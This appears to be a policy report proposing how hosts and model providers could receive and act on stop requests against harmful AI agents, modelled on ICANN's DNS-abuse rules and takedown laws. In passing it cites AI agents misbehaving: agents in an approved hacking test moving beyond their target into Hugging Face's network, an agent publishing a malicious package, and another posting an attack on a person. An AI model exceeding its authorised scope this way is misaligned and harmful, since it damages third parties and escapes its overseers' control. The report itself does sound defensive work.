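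Evidence is actionable if the information readily available to the registrar lets it reasonably judge whether someone is using the domain for DNS abuse. For phishing, a screenshot and the full web address are often enough. A registrar has to investigate a report even if it is incomplete, and ICANN expects it to consider relevant information it can easily get, such as the customer's account history.

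The registrar can choose how to respond, partly because suspension can hurt innocent people. ICANN gives the example of a car dealership chain with a phishing page on one franchisee's part of the site. The registrar can't disable that page alone. Suspending the domain would also shut down the company's email and the other franchisees' pages, so the registrar may instead ask the company to remove the page by a certain date.

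### The missing deadline

The contract doesn't define "promptly". ICANN considers a fixed deadline impossible because cases differ so much. In one of its examples, a registrar suspends a five-day-old domain with a fake bank login within two business days. In another, a registrar contacts a dealership chain within three. Neither period is binding. If ICANN asks, the registrar must explain why its timing was reasonable, and ICANN decides case by case.

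The contract also leaves open how thorough an investigation must be, how much disruption is enough and what the registrar must tell the person who complained. But the missing deadline would matter most to someone harmed by an agent, since even two business days would be far too slow for the clinic. Some takedown laws set fixed deadlines, so ICANN's approach isn't the only option.

### How ICANN enforces the contract

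ICANN said in a release that it had opened 192 investigations in the first six months after the amendments took effect and had resolved 154 of them. Registrars and registries had suspended more than 2,700 domains as a result. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), a registrar's summary of ICANN's figures, gives a total of nearly 530 investigations by 5 April 2026. ICANN had resolved more than 480 of them, and they had helped to stop or disrupt the abuse of more than 25,000 domains. ICANN opened an average of 32 investigations a month in the first six months and about 19 a month after that. The drop could mean that registrars had improved or that ICANN was pursuing fewer cases.

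ICANN rarely issues formal breach notices. In its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026), Leticia Castillo, who leads the enforcement team, counted four under the new rules by 5 December 2025. ICANN sent another in January because a registrar had failed to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains allegedly linked to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. This notice is more relevant to the clinic than the other four because it concerned abuse outside the closed list, which shows that ICANN is willing to enforce the older, broader duty to investigate.

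ICANN can also end a registrar's contract. CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026) describes how Trustname.com, an Estonian registrar, repeatedly failed to deal properly with reports of phishing and other DNS abuse. ICANN sent it four breach notices between June and August 2026 and set its accreditation to end on 11 September. ICANN more often ends contracts over money. In April 2026 it sent termination notices to eleven registrars, mainly over unpaid fees, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026).

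Most abuse complaints to ICANN never reach a registrar. Between July 2025 and June 2026, ICANN (2026) received an average of 1,329 a month. Of the complaints it dealt with, it closed 97% as invalid and sent 3% to registrars. These figures include one unusual month in which ICANN closed 6,000 invalid complaints. Without that month, the invalid share would still be about 95%.

A complaint to ICANN can be invalid even when the complainant is right about the abuse. In ICANN's (2026) breakdown of phishing complaints for the year to May 2026, about 45% of the invalid ones concerned domains that were already out of action. In another 41%, ICANN had no evidence that anyone had reported the domain to a registrar or registry first. The clinic should therefore report the domain to the registrar before complaining to ICANN, and keep the confirmation.

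Complaints that ICANN takes up with registrars are much more successful. ICANN closed 202 phishing cases with registrars in that year, and in 136 of them the registrar suspended the domain. In 44 others, the registrar didn't have actionable evidence. ICANN sent no notices about the 24-hour line for authorities. Registrars may be complying with that requirement, or authorities may not be taking their complaints to ICANN.

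ICANN received 750 abuse complaints against registrars in July 2026. That month, it sent registrars one breach notice across all types of violation, and no suspension or termination notices (ICANN, 2026).

### Whether the amendments reduced abuse

ICANN's best example of success is .top, a domain ending with a long history of abuse. According to ICANN's *Responses to the GNSO Council DNS Abuse Small Team* (2025), the .top registry built systems to deal with the problem after ICANN took action under the amended contract. Before the amendments, the contract had no such requirement for ICANN to enforce. ICANN reports that abuse under .top then fell markedly and that the registry had dealt with hundreds of thousands of domains. But ICANN is evaluating its own work, and attackers who lose domains under one ending can buy them under another.

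Several outside groups also measure abuse. The DNS Research Federation's *DNS Abuse Mitigation Report* examines how quickly registrars and registries act on phishing and malware. The NetBeacon Institute launched its measurement platform before the amendments took effect, so it has a baseline. Interisle (2026) used block lists and registration data to examine malicious domains registered in 2025.

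These measurements depend on deciding which domains are malicious. In a message to an ICANN mailing list, Farzaneh (2026) compared relying on block lists alone to accepting hearsay in court, and wanted evidence of what someone had done with the domain. If a list includes harmless domains, a registrar that rightly leaves them alone will look slow. But outsiders can't see registrars' customer records, so they would find it hard to measure the whole market without such lists.

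There is fairly good evidence that ICANN can make individual companies act, but weaker evidence that abuse has fallen overall. In June 2026, a speaker told ICANN's committee of governments that even narrowly defined DNS abuse was "still rampant", according to ICANN's *GAC Discussion on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026).

### The policy work of 2025 and 2026

The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) develops ICANN's policies for generic domains. In December 2025 its council voted to start work on two more rules. One would add safeguards to the software connections that let customers register many domains at once, but the council has put off convening the group that would work on it. The other would address attackers who own many domains and lose only the one that somebody reports.

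GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (18 August 2026) contains a draft of the second rule. A registrar with actionable evidence that a customer registered a domain for DNS abuse would have to check only its own customers' domains for related ones that are also involved. The rule wouldn't apply if someone had hijacked a legitimate domain.

Business users wanted the policy to include "mandatory time-bound action", according to the ICANN Business Constituency (2026). But NCSG (2025), which represents non-commercial users, warned that registrars could suspend legitimate customers because of a loose association, and wanted those customers to have a chance to respond.

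The draft keeps the word "promptly", although some members of the working group wanted a precise time limit. The group argues that any single deadline would be too long for some cases and too short for others. This is a reasonable argument against a deadline for solving the problem, but a weaker one against a deadline for reviewing the report, since registrars already have to review authorities' reports within 24 hours.

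The public had 40 days to comment on the draft. The working group then has to write a final version, which the GNSO council and ICANN's board must both approve before it can bind registrars.

### What a similar duty for agent operators would need

ICANN's contract works partly because it puts the duty to act on the registrar. If only the domain's holder had that duty, nobody would have to act when the holder was away. A promise by the man to answer complaints about his agent would also fail when he was away. A contract for agent operators would need to put a duty on a company that can stop the agent without the operator's help.

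Every model provider would also have to sign, because one that adopted strict rules alone might lose customers to a more relaxed competitor. Accredited registrars for generic domains must all accept ICANN's terms, so none can attract customers by openly promising to ignore complaints. But ICANN has no such contract covering country endings such as .uk, and in July 2026 it rejected 45 abuse complaints about them.

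Someone has to be able to end the contract. A model provider can already close a customer's account, but no organisation can shut out a model provider that ignores reports, as ICANN can with a registrar. An industry group could write a common contract, but it would achieve little if companies could refuse to sign and carry on as before. Termination is also too slow to stop a particular agent, as the months of breach notices to Trustname.com show, but it would give providers a reason to answer later reports.

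A closed list of harms would help staff decide quickly. It might include overloading a website, breaking into a computer, spreading malware and continuing to contact someone who has asked the agent to stop. Staff could check for most of these in logs and messages. MJ Rathbun's post attacking Scott Shambaugh would be harder to include, because someone would have to judge whether it was unfair or defamatory.

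Any list will miss some harms, so it would make sense to copy ICANN, which requires registrars to investigate any abuse and holds them to a stricter duty to stop the kinds on its list. Providers should also have to search their own records, as registrars do. Otherwise a provider could reject the clinic's report because it didn't include an account name. If the provider found the man's agent, it could check whether he was running others causing the same trouble.

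ICANN runs two rounds of audits a year in addition to handling complaints. It checks whether registrars followed the contract, and lets them decide whether a domain is abusive. An auditor of model providers could often work the same way, without reading customers' conversations. The auditor would need to see when each report arrived, who reviewed it and what the company did.

The agent contract should also include the deadline that ICANN's contract lacks. For example, it could require that someone with the power to pause the agent review any report of continuing harm within an hour and decide what to do. Round-the-clock staffing would be expensive for small companies, but registrars of all sizes already have to provide it for reports from authorities.

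There are at least three places to put such a duty:

| Where | Who would sign | What the other party could withdraw | Who would escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model provider's terms | Every customer of that provider | Access to the model | People who run open-weight models themselves |
| An agent marketplace's terms | Developers who offer agents there | The listing, and any copies that the marketplace runs | People who build their own agents or get them elsewhere |
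| An agent registry's terms | People who want a name or ID from it | The name or ID | People who do without one |

A model provider's terms are the best of these for the clinic, because the man has already accepted some. He built his own agent, so he never dealt with a marketplace, and he had no reason to register it. But those terms are between him and the provider. They may allow the provider to cut him off, but they don't require it to do so when the clinic complains. Creating that requirement would take a second contract, between the provider and an organization in a role like ICANN's.

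Agent registries are more like the domain system, though the resemblance can be misleading. Open Agent Registry, a company applying to run a new domain ending called .agent, has already written an abuse policy. The *.agent DNS Abuse Policy* (2026) commits the company to confirming reports within two business days, accepting anonymous ones and, with some exceptions, telling reporters what it did. The company could also put a domain on hold, which would stop the domain from working.

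Despite its name, the policy covers domain names, not what an agent does. It uses ICANN's five categories of DNS abuse, and the company won't judge complaints about the content of a customer's service. If the man's agent had a .agent address, the company would refer the clinic elsewhere, and putting the domain on hold wouldn't stop the flood anyway.

The policy isn't in force, since ICANN hasn't approved .agent and nobody has registered a name under it. The company could still add a rule requiring anyone with a .agent name to provide a working contact and stop an agent that is causing harm. The rule would help with operators who value the name, such as businesses that advertise their agents under it. An operator who didn't care about the name could give it up and leave the agent running.

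## Takedown laws and trusted flaggers as models for stop requests

Takedown laws let people ask a company to remove material that someone else has put online. Some set deadlines in hours, while ICANN's contract only requires registrars to stop abuse "promptly". Lawmakers wrote these laws for songs, photos and posts, so few would help the clinic directly. But they deal with the same situation, in which an outsider asks a company to act against its own customer and the company can't be sure who is right.

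### How takedown laws work

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, enacted in 1998, lets a copyright owner send a notice to a company that stores an unauthorised copy of their work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the notice must identify the original work and the location of the copy. It must also include contact details, a signature and a statement that the owner believes in good faith that nobody authorised the copy. The company must then remove the copy "expeditiously" and promptly tell the customer who posted it.

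The customer can reply with a *counter-notice*, a sworn statement that they believe the company removed the material by mistake. They must give their name and address and agree that a US federal court can hear the dispute. The company then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright owner tells it they have sued, so a mistaken takedown can last two to three weeks. Scott Shambaugh couldn't have used section 512 against MJ Rathbun's post, because he didn't own its copyright.

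The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers any illegal content. Under Article 16, anyone can send a notice to a hosting company. The notice must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, and normally include the sender's name and email address. The company must decide in a timely and careful way, but has no fixed deadline. If it restricts the content, Article 17 requires it to give the customer its reasons. Article 20 gives the customer and the sender at least six months to complain about the decision.

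According to an outline of the Act by EMR (2022), a German media-law institute, Articles 16 and 17 apply to all hosting services, but Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which also publish what their users store. The man's host rents him a server and publishes nothing, so if the Act covers the host, it has to accept notices but doesn't need a complaint system.

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the depicted person's consent. That person, or someone they authorise, can send the platform a signed request with the image's location, their contact details and a brief good-faith statement. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

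The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. A platform that doesn't comply risks a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). Victims who get no removal or response within 48 hours can report the platform on a website described in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC also advises platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, give each request a tracking number and tell the person what happened. All of this would help the clinic, because it isn't a customer of the man's host or his model provider.

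The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives companies one hour to remove material after receiving an order from a national authority. The order must include the authority's reasons and the material's exact location. If the order lacks information needed to carry it out, the hour starts only when the authority supplies the rest. The company must keep the removed material for six months in case a court or the authority reverses the decision.

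| Law | Who starts the process | What they must provide | Deadline | What the company risks | How its customer can object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US section 512 | Copyright owner | The work, the copy's location, contact details, signature, good-faith statement | "Expeditiously" | Losing its protection from damages | Counter-notice |
| EU DSA | Anyone | Explanation, exact location, usually name and email, good-faith statement | "Timely" | Liability for the content; fines | Complaint, if the company is an online platform |
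| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Person in the image | Location, contact details, signature, good-faith statement | 48 hours | $53,088 per violation | No procedure in the Act |
| EU terrorist-content regulation | National authority | Reasons and exact location | One hour | Fines, up to 4% of worldwide turnover for persistent failures | Challenge in court |

Since 20 February 2026, platforms in India have had three hours to remove unlawful content after a government or court notification, down from 36, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours*. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) gives the new limits as two to three hours, down from between 24 and 36, and notes that they apply to all content, not just AI-generated posts. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown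 for illegal content* reports that the government also shortened the time for handling users' complaints.

The one-hour and three-hour deadlines start after an authority has decided that the material is unlawful, so the company only has to find and remove it. India's two-hour limit is an exception because it covers people's complaints about intimate images of themselves. The clinic's host would have to find the agent and also decide whether the complaint is justified, which makes a one-hour deadline harder to meet.

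### Why companies act, and why they remove too much

A company needs a reason to act on a notice, and a good notice form doesn't provide one. The U.S. Copyright Office says companies never have to comply with a section 512 notice. They usually do because compliance earns them a *safe harbor*, which protects them from paying damages for their customers' copyright infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. The companies cooperate with copyright owners but don't have to monitor everything their customers post.

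The DSA creates a similar incentive. A hosting company isn't liable for illegal material unless it knows about the material and fails to act quickly. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the material is illegal. A notice therefore has to be precise to put the company's protection at risk.

The threat behind a notice matters even to a company that does as little as it can. The Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied forwarded almost no copyright complaints, but it took those from the anti-piracy group BREIN seriously.

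Section 512 also makes companies easier to contact. To claim the safe harbor, a company that stores customers' material must list a contact for notices, called a designated agent, in a public directory and on its own website. After sending a notice, a copyright owner can ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the customer, but must swear to use the name only to protect the copyright. The clinic has no directory of model providers' contacts and no simple procedure for learning the man's name.

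The same incentives encourage companies to remove lawful material. Suppose a platform receives a removal request that has a probability *p* of being valid. Ignoring a valid request costs the platform *L* in penalties. Removing a lawful image costs it *c*, perhaps because an annoyed customer leaves. On average, ignoring the request costs *pL* and removing the image costs (1 − *p*)*c*, so removal is cheaper whenever

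*p* > *c* / (*L* + *c*).

If losing the customer costs a platform $50 and the penalty for ignoring a valid request is $53,088, removal is cheaper even when only one request in a thousand is valid. If the FTC penalises only one in a hundred of the valid requests that platforms ignore, the expected penalty falls to about $531, and removal is still cheaper when one request in ten is valid. Having someone examine the request would also cost money.

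The TAKE IT DOWN Act strengthens platforms' incentive to remove images by protecting good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The protection applies only if the facts made the unlawful publication apparent. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) reports critics' argument that a person who posted a lawful image cannot challenge a good-faith removal. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the result a "sweeping speech-removal regime with few safeguards".

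Violations are also easy to prove. Reed Smith advises companies in *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* that one complaint is enough if it shows a valid request and an image that is still online. The FTC sent warning letters to several unnamed platforms as soon as enforcement began, according to the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). Platforms therefore have good reason to be cautious, but the duty is only months old, and the critics' warnings of excessive removals are still predictions.

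### Trusted flaggers

One way to reduce mistakes is to prioritise reports from people who make fewer of them. Under Article 22 of the DSA, online platforms must give priority to notices from *trusted flaggers*, which are organisations that a national regulator has vetted. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, these organisations must be based in the EU, be independent of online platforms, have expertise in finding a particular kind of illegal content, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. Approval in one EU country is valid across the EU.

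Platforms must decide on trusted flaggers' notices "without undue delay", according to *Trusted flaggers*, a page from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. These notices get priority over others only within the flagger's area of expertise, and the rule doesn't set a deadline in hours. The platform still has to check whether the content is illegal, and it can refuse to remove it.

The number of trusted flaggers grew from 46 in October 2025 (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, *There is literally zero funding*, 2026) to over 70 by 29 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*, 2026). They include child protection groups, consumer organisations, an animal welfare charity and BREIN.

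One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that it had spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours getting approved. Flaggers' workloads were increasing while their resources stayed the same, and platforms often had different priorities from flaggers. These findings come from only seven organisations, and Sekwenz and colleagues did not interview platforms or regulators. Still, a small charity might struggle to run a service that has to answer people harmed by agents within minutes.

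The European Commission expects trusted flaggers' notices to be more accurate than an average user's, though this is not a measured result. Each flagger has to publish a report at least once a year. The report must count its notices by company, type of content and outcome, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces the Act's text. These counts can show how often companies act on a flagger's notices.

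The required figures don't include an error rate, and readers can't calculate one from them. If a flagger sends 1,000 notices and platforms remove the content in 900 cases, the flagger may be right 90% of the time, or the platforms may be removing lawful content to be safe. To measure accuracy, an independent reviewer would have to check a sample of the notices. Sekwenz and colleagues found that platforms' own published data can misrepresent flaggers' work.

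Regulators can suspend or revoke a flagger's status if its notices are imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported. The European Commission's draft guidelines cover this process and the technical arrangements for giving notices priority. The Commission plans to adopt the final version in the second half of 2026.

### What changes when the complaint is about an agent

Companies can judge much reported content by looking at it. PyPI could examine the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 had published, and removed it after about an hour. But the clinic can't send the man's host a copy of what his agent is doing. It can send log lines, which the host has to compare with its own traffic records. Only the man and his model provider can see why the agent keeps loading the form.

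Those records still wouldn't show whether the clinic had agreed to the traffic. Some companies pay for a load test, a deliberate flood of traffic that shows how many visitors a website can handle. Copyright notices have the same problem, because a video site can't tell from a film clip whether the person who posted it has a licence. Under Section 512, the site accepts the copyright owner's signed statement, and the customer can contradict it. A stop request could work the same way, but the exchange would have to be much faster.

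At 12 page loads a second, the man's agent would load the clinic's form about 2.1 million times in 48 hours, 130,000 times in three hours and 43,000 times in one hour. Even under the one-hour deadline for terrorist content, patients would be unable to book for much of the morning.

A mistaken stop is harder to undo than a mistaken removal. A platform can restore a photo exactly as it was. But suppose a shop owner's agent is moving customer orders to a new computer system, and a host halts it halfway through, leaving some orders in each system. The agent's logins may expire before anyone restarts it. If the shop had to wait 10 business days, as it would under section 512, it could lose two weeks of business. Keeping a copy of the agent's memory and files would help, but the shop would still have missed deliveries.

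The duty to remove identical copies doesn't transfer well to agents either. Platforms can use a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file, to recognise an image they have already removed. But a thousand people may run identical agent software with different instructions, and only one of those agents may be flooding a clinic. Stopping every copy would also stop the agents of 999 people who have done nothing wrong.

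The legal incentive may be the hardest part to copy. A safe harbor gives a company a reason to act only if the company would otherwise face a serious risk of paying damages, and it isn't clear that the clinic could win a lawsuit against the man's host or model provider. The DSA might not help, because its notices concern illegal information that a company stores. The clinic would have to argue that the agent's program on the server counts as such information, and that argument would be even harder to make against a model provider.

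### A possible notice rule for agents

A law on stop requests would therefore need to create a duty to respond, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. It could combine that duty with parts of the other laws:

| Part of the rule | Proposal | Closest existing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Anyone an agent is harming, or someone acting for them, without needing an account | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Notice | IP address or other identifier, exact times, evidence, the continuing harm, contact details and a signed statement that the sender didn't authorise the activity | Section 512 |
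| Recipient | Any host or model provider that can restrict the agent, with its contact in a public directory | Section 512 |
| Deadline | A person with the power to act reviews the notice within an hour; the hour starts when the notice contains enough information to find the agent | EU terrorist-content regulation |
| Restriction | The narrowest one likely to end the harm, which lapses after 24 hours unless the company confirms the harm | None |
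| Objection | Both sides receive reasons and can object; a person answers the operator within four hours | DSA Articles 17 and 20 |
| Penalty | A fine for failing to review the notice in time | TAKE IT DOWN Act |

Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act's penalty, this one wouldn't apply to a host that examines the evidence and reasonably refuses to act. Hosts would have a strong reason to read every complaint, but much less reason to stop every agent that someone complains about. The rule could also protect companies from lawsuits over careful decisions, whether they stop an agent or leave it running. That protection shouldn't cover a host that shuts down a customer's whole server when it could have blocked traffic to one website.

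If the clinic sent its report at 08:40, someone at the host would have to review it by 09:40. They could find the traffic in the host's records, block it and send the man the reasons. If the clinic had ordered a load test from him, he could send the agreement and expect an answer within four hours. A model provider would find the deadline harder to meet with only the clinic's IP log, so the hour wouldn't start until it had enough information to find the account. A careless provider could abuse that exception by repeatedly asking for more details, so a regulator would need to see those requests.

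Small hosts that can't afford night staff might make superficial decisions to meet the deadline. An exemption like the one Article 19 of the DSA gives small platforms would reduce the cost, but people running harmful agents could then choose exempt hosts. Small hosts could share an abuse desk instead. The rule would also need penalties for dishonest notices, since a company could send one to interrupt a rival's business.

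Trusted flaggers could help with complaints that a host struggles to check. National incident-response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks, are the most obvious candidates. They understand server logs, often have staff on call and may receive complaints from several victims of the same agent. If forty clinics reported the same agent to one team, the team could combine their logs and send the host a single well-supported notice.

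One such team, Latvia's CERT.LV, became a trusted flagger for cyber violence in March 2026, according to the European Commission's list. The Central Bank of Ireland has the same status for scams and fraud, so it would be a natural choice for reporting agents that deceive bank customers. But Article 22 applies only to online platforms, so neither organisation can use its status to get priority from an ordinary host or a model provider. A rule for agents would have to require those companies to give trusted flaggers' reports priority too.

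Research groups that investigate agents, such as Transluce, could also be flaggers. They may be better than a national team at recognising which company's agents are responsible. A regulator would have to check whether these groups depend on AI companies for money or access to models, since a flagger might hesitate to report a company that could withdraw either.

Approval should also depend on how quickly an organisation can answer, which the DSA's criteria don't mention. A flagger that opens at 10:00 would only delay the clinic's complaint, so the clinic should always be able to write to the host directly.

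## Deciding on a stop request and carrying it out

Suppose the clinic's email has reached someone at the host who can pause the man's server. The host can see heavy traffic from the server to the clinic's website, but it doesn't yet know whether the clinic agreed to it. Finding out may take hours, and the host has to decide what to do in the meantime.

### From the report to a restriction

An abuse desk could handle a stop request in seven steps:

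1. Confirm that the agent belongs to a customer or to the company itself. The host looks up who was renting 192.0.2.44 at 07:52 that morning. A model provider would search its records for calls from that address, and should include its own test runs. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer days before it discovered that its own agents were the attackers.
2. Match the report to the logs. The host checks whether the server was contacting the clinic's website at the times in the email, and about how often.
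3. Rate the urgency. Harm that is still growing comes first, especially if nobody can undo it. Patients can book again once the flood ends, but an agent copying their medical records could do permanent damage in minutes.
4. Choose the mildest measure that is likely to end the harm.
5. Preserve the evidence before doing anything that might erase it. A checklist in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, includes logs, conversation history, the material the agent retrieved and a copy of its memory.
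6. Answer the reporter. The host tells the clinic what it has done and asks whether the harm has stopped, which the clinic can check by loading its own booking form.
7. Review the decision. The host finishes its check, hears from the man, and then lifts, keeps or tightens the restriction.

A report checked against the logs may turn out to be a real incident, a false alarm or what *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for how AI companies should respond to dangerous models, calls a *benign positive*. In a benign positive, the alert is accurate, but someone approved the activity. The receptionist's complaint would be one if the clinic had ordered a load test and forgotten to tell her.

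Desks can be too quick to assume that activity is benign. OpenAI's staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June, although responders had traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff may have thought this was part of the test, which OpenAI had approved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Staff should therefore check what the approval covers, because permission to attack a practice target doesn't extend to the network around it.

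### When to pause before the check is finished

The host can compare the expected harm from pausing the agent now with the expected harm from waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *C* the harm from wrongly restricting the agent, *H* the harm per hour if the report is true, and *t* the number of hours a full check takes.

If the host pauses the agent and the report is false, the mistake costs *C*. The report is false with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of pausing is (1 − *p*)*C*. If the host waits and the report is true, the harm continues for *t* hours, so the expected cost of waiting is *pHt*. Pausing is cheaper when

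*pHt* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *Ht*).

In an invented example, a wrongful pause costs $1,000, the harm is $5,000 an hour and a full check takes four hours. The threshold for pausing is a probability of 1,000 / (1,000 + 20,000), or about 5%, that the report is true, so the host should pause the agent even if the report is probably false. Terminating the agent might cost $50,000 if the report is false, because the customer loses work that nobody can restore. The threshold for termination is then 50,000 / (50,000 + 20,000), or about 71%.

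The same report can therefore justify a mild measure but not a severe one. Suppose the clinic loses $300 an hour and the check takes one hour. If blocking traffic to the clinic's website would cost the man $20, the threshold for the block is about 6%. Pausing his whole server would also interrupt his other programs. If the pause would cost him $500, the threshold for it is about 63%. Even if the host is 90% sure, it should choose the block, because both measures end the flood and the block does less damage if the host is wrong.

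Suppose the cost of a wrongful pause also grows with time, at *c* dollars an hour, so that *C* = *ct*. The hours cancel out, and the threshold becomes *c* / (*c* + *H*). The length of the check then no longer affects whether to pause first, though a faster check still reduces the loss from a mistake in either direction.

The formula assumes that the measure ends all the harm. If it would end only half, the host should halve *H*, which raises the threshold. The formula also assumes that harm accumulates steadily. If an agent is about to publish stolen medical records, most of the harm may come in the next ten minutes, and an hourly average would understate the case for pausing the agent.

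A more serious difficulty is that the losses fall on different people. The clinic suffers *H*, while the man and his host bear most of *C*. A host that counted only its own losses might set *H* close to zero. That would push the threshold towards 100%, and the host would almost never pause a paying customer's agent. The rule works only if the host gives the clinic's losses the same weight as its customer's, and a host may need a legal duty or the threat of a penalty to do that.

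### Why most flagged reports may be false

The host also has to estimate *p*, and even a good quick check can leave it low. In another invented example, a model provider receives 10,000 stop requests, of which 1% are true. Its quick check flags as true 95% of the true requests and 5% of the false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reports | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| False reports | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
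| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged reports, about 16%, are true. The check is accurate, but there are so many false reports that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the true ones it correctly flags.

With the costs from the first example, 16% is high enough to justify a pause but far too low to justify a termination. Pausing all 590 agents would prevent $1.9 million of harm and cost $495,000 in mistaken pauses. Terminating them would prevent the same harm but cost almost $25 million in mistaken terminations.

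A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share of true reports to about 78% among those flagged twice, which is enough for termination. The second check has to use different evidence, such as the agent's instructions or the operator's answer. If staff search the same traffic log again, they will probably repeat any mistake they made the first time.

The result depends heavily on the share of reports that are true, and no published figure exists for stop requests. If 20% were true instead of 1%, about 83% of the reports flagged by a single check would be true. ICANN closes about 97% of abuse complaints about domains as invalid, but many of those complaints concern real abuse that has already ended, so a desk shouldn't use that figure to estimate *p*. It should record how its own cases turn out and update its estimate. A low threshold also makes it easier for a rival to get an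 honest customer's agent paused.

In this example, staff see about five false reports for every true one, even after the quick check. O'Brien and colleagues warn of *alert fatigue*, in which people who see too many false alarms stop taking alerts seriously. The check also missed five true reports. The desk should tell those reporters what it couldn't confirm, so that they can send better evidence.

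### The ladder of measures

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction that a model provider can impose after releasing a model. It can block particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove capabilities, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. They describe these as a toolbox from which a company can combine several measures. For one harmful agent, it is more useful to arrange such measures from mild to severe and add some that newer guidance covers, such as revoking credentials:

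| Measure | What it does | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throttle | Limits how often the agent can act or call the model | The same harm, more slowly |
| Remove a tool | Takes away the browser, for example, but leaves email | Harm through the remaining tools |
| Revoke credentials | Cancels the passwords and keys that give the agent access | Anything that needs no login, or uses a credential nobody has found |
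| Pause | Freezes the agent and keeps its memory and files | Sub-agents and scripts on other machines |
| End the instance | Closes the run for good | Scheduled restarts and sub-agents |
| Suspend the account | Cuts off all the customer's agents at that company | Agents that use another company |
| Withdraw the model | Cuts off every customer's agents | Scripts that don't need the model, and agents that switch to another one |

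The order can change with the case, because revoking one password may be harmless or may stop a hospital's whole appointment system. The host's block on traffic to the clinic isn't in the table, but it resembles removing a tool for a single website.

In a scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of requests that customers can send each hour, and people use the extra capacity to run agents for political disruption and the theft of trade secrets. The company responds with a throttle, restoring the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It then identifies the people responsible and lifts the limit several months later. A throttle suits harm that depends on volume, like the clinic's flood, but it wouldn't help much against an agent that needs only one request to delete a database.

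When other systems depend on an agent's work, the Non-Human & AI Identity Journal, an industry publication, suggests isolating sensitive tools and letting the agent read data but not change it. If a pharmacy's agent checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations but is also sending offensive messages, the provider could remove its messaging tool and leave the checks running.

A pause is often the best choice when the desk isn't sure what is happening. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates *containment*, which halts an incident, from removing the threat later. A contained system may still exist as long as it can't operate freely. The paper is about advanced AI systems that escape human control altogether, but the distinction is also useful for a booking agent. The host can stop the flood now and decide in the afternoon whether the man should lose his server.

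At the other end of the ladder, withdrawing a model can harm thousands of innocent customers. If withdrawal would cost them $10 million, the first example's threshold rises to 99.8%, so one victim's complaint would almost never justify it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on them. A company might hesitate much longer over a model that runs other companies' products. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on backup systems with safety-critical customers in advance and writing the right to restrict access into contracts.

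Withdrawing a model may also be difficult. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that large models run in data centres around the world, which companies design to keep working when one part fails, and that a developer may not control all of them. The measures in *Deployment Corrections* work only for models that a company itself serves. If the man had downloaded an open-weight model, its developer would have had no account to suspend.

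### Who can act, and how to lift a restriction

Someone on duty has to be able to act at any hour without waiting for a manager. O'Brien and colleagues compare this to the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker on the line can pull to pause production. An abuse desk could let every staff member impose a short pause but require a manager's approval to close an account.

Software could impose some of the milder measures itself. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system that can take reversible steps on its own, such as disconnecting a live session, but needs a person's approval for irreversible ones, such as wiping data. The system must write a script for reversing each measure it proposes. It also tests containment measures on a simulated copy of the network, which helps it avoid disconnecting something everyone needs. A host could likewise block traffic to a single website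 automatically when the logs match a report, but leave deletions to staff.

The customer should know how to get a restriction lifted. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on security inside companies, describes some restrictions that users can remove by passing a check and others that the security team may lift only after interviewing the user and their manager. The man's host could lift the block once he has set a limit on repeated requests and someone has confirmed that the limit works.

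### Checking that the agent has stopped

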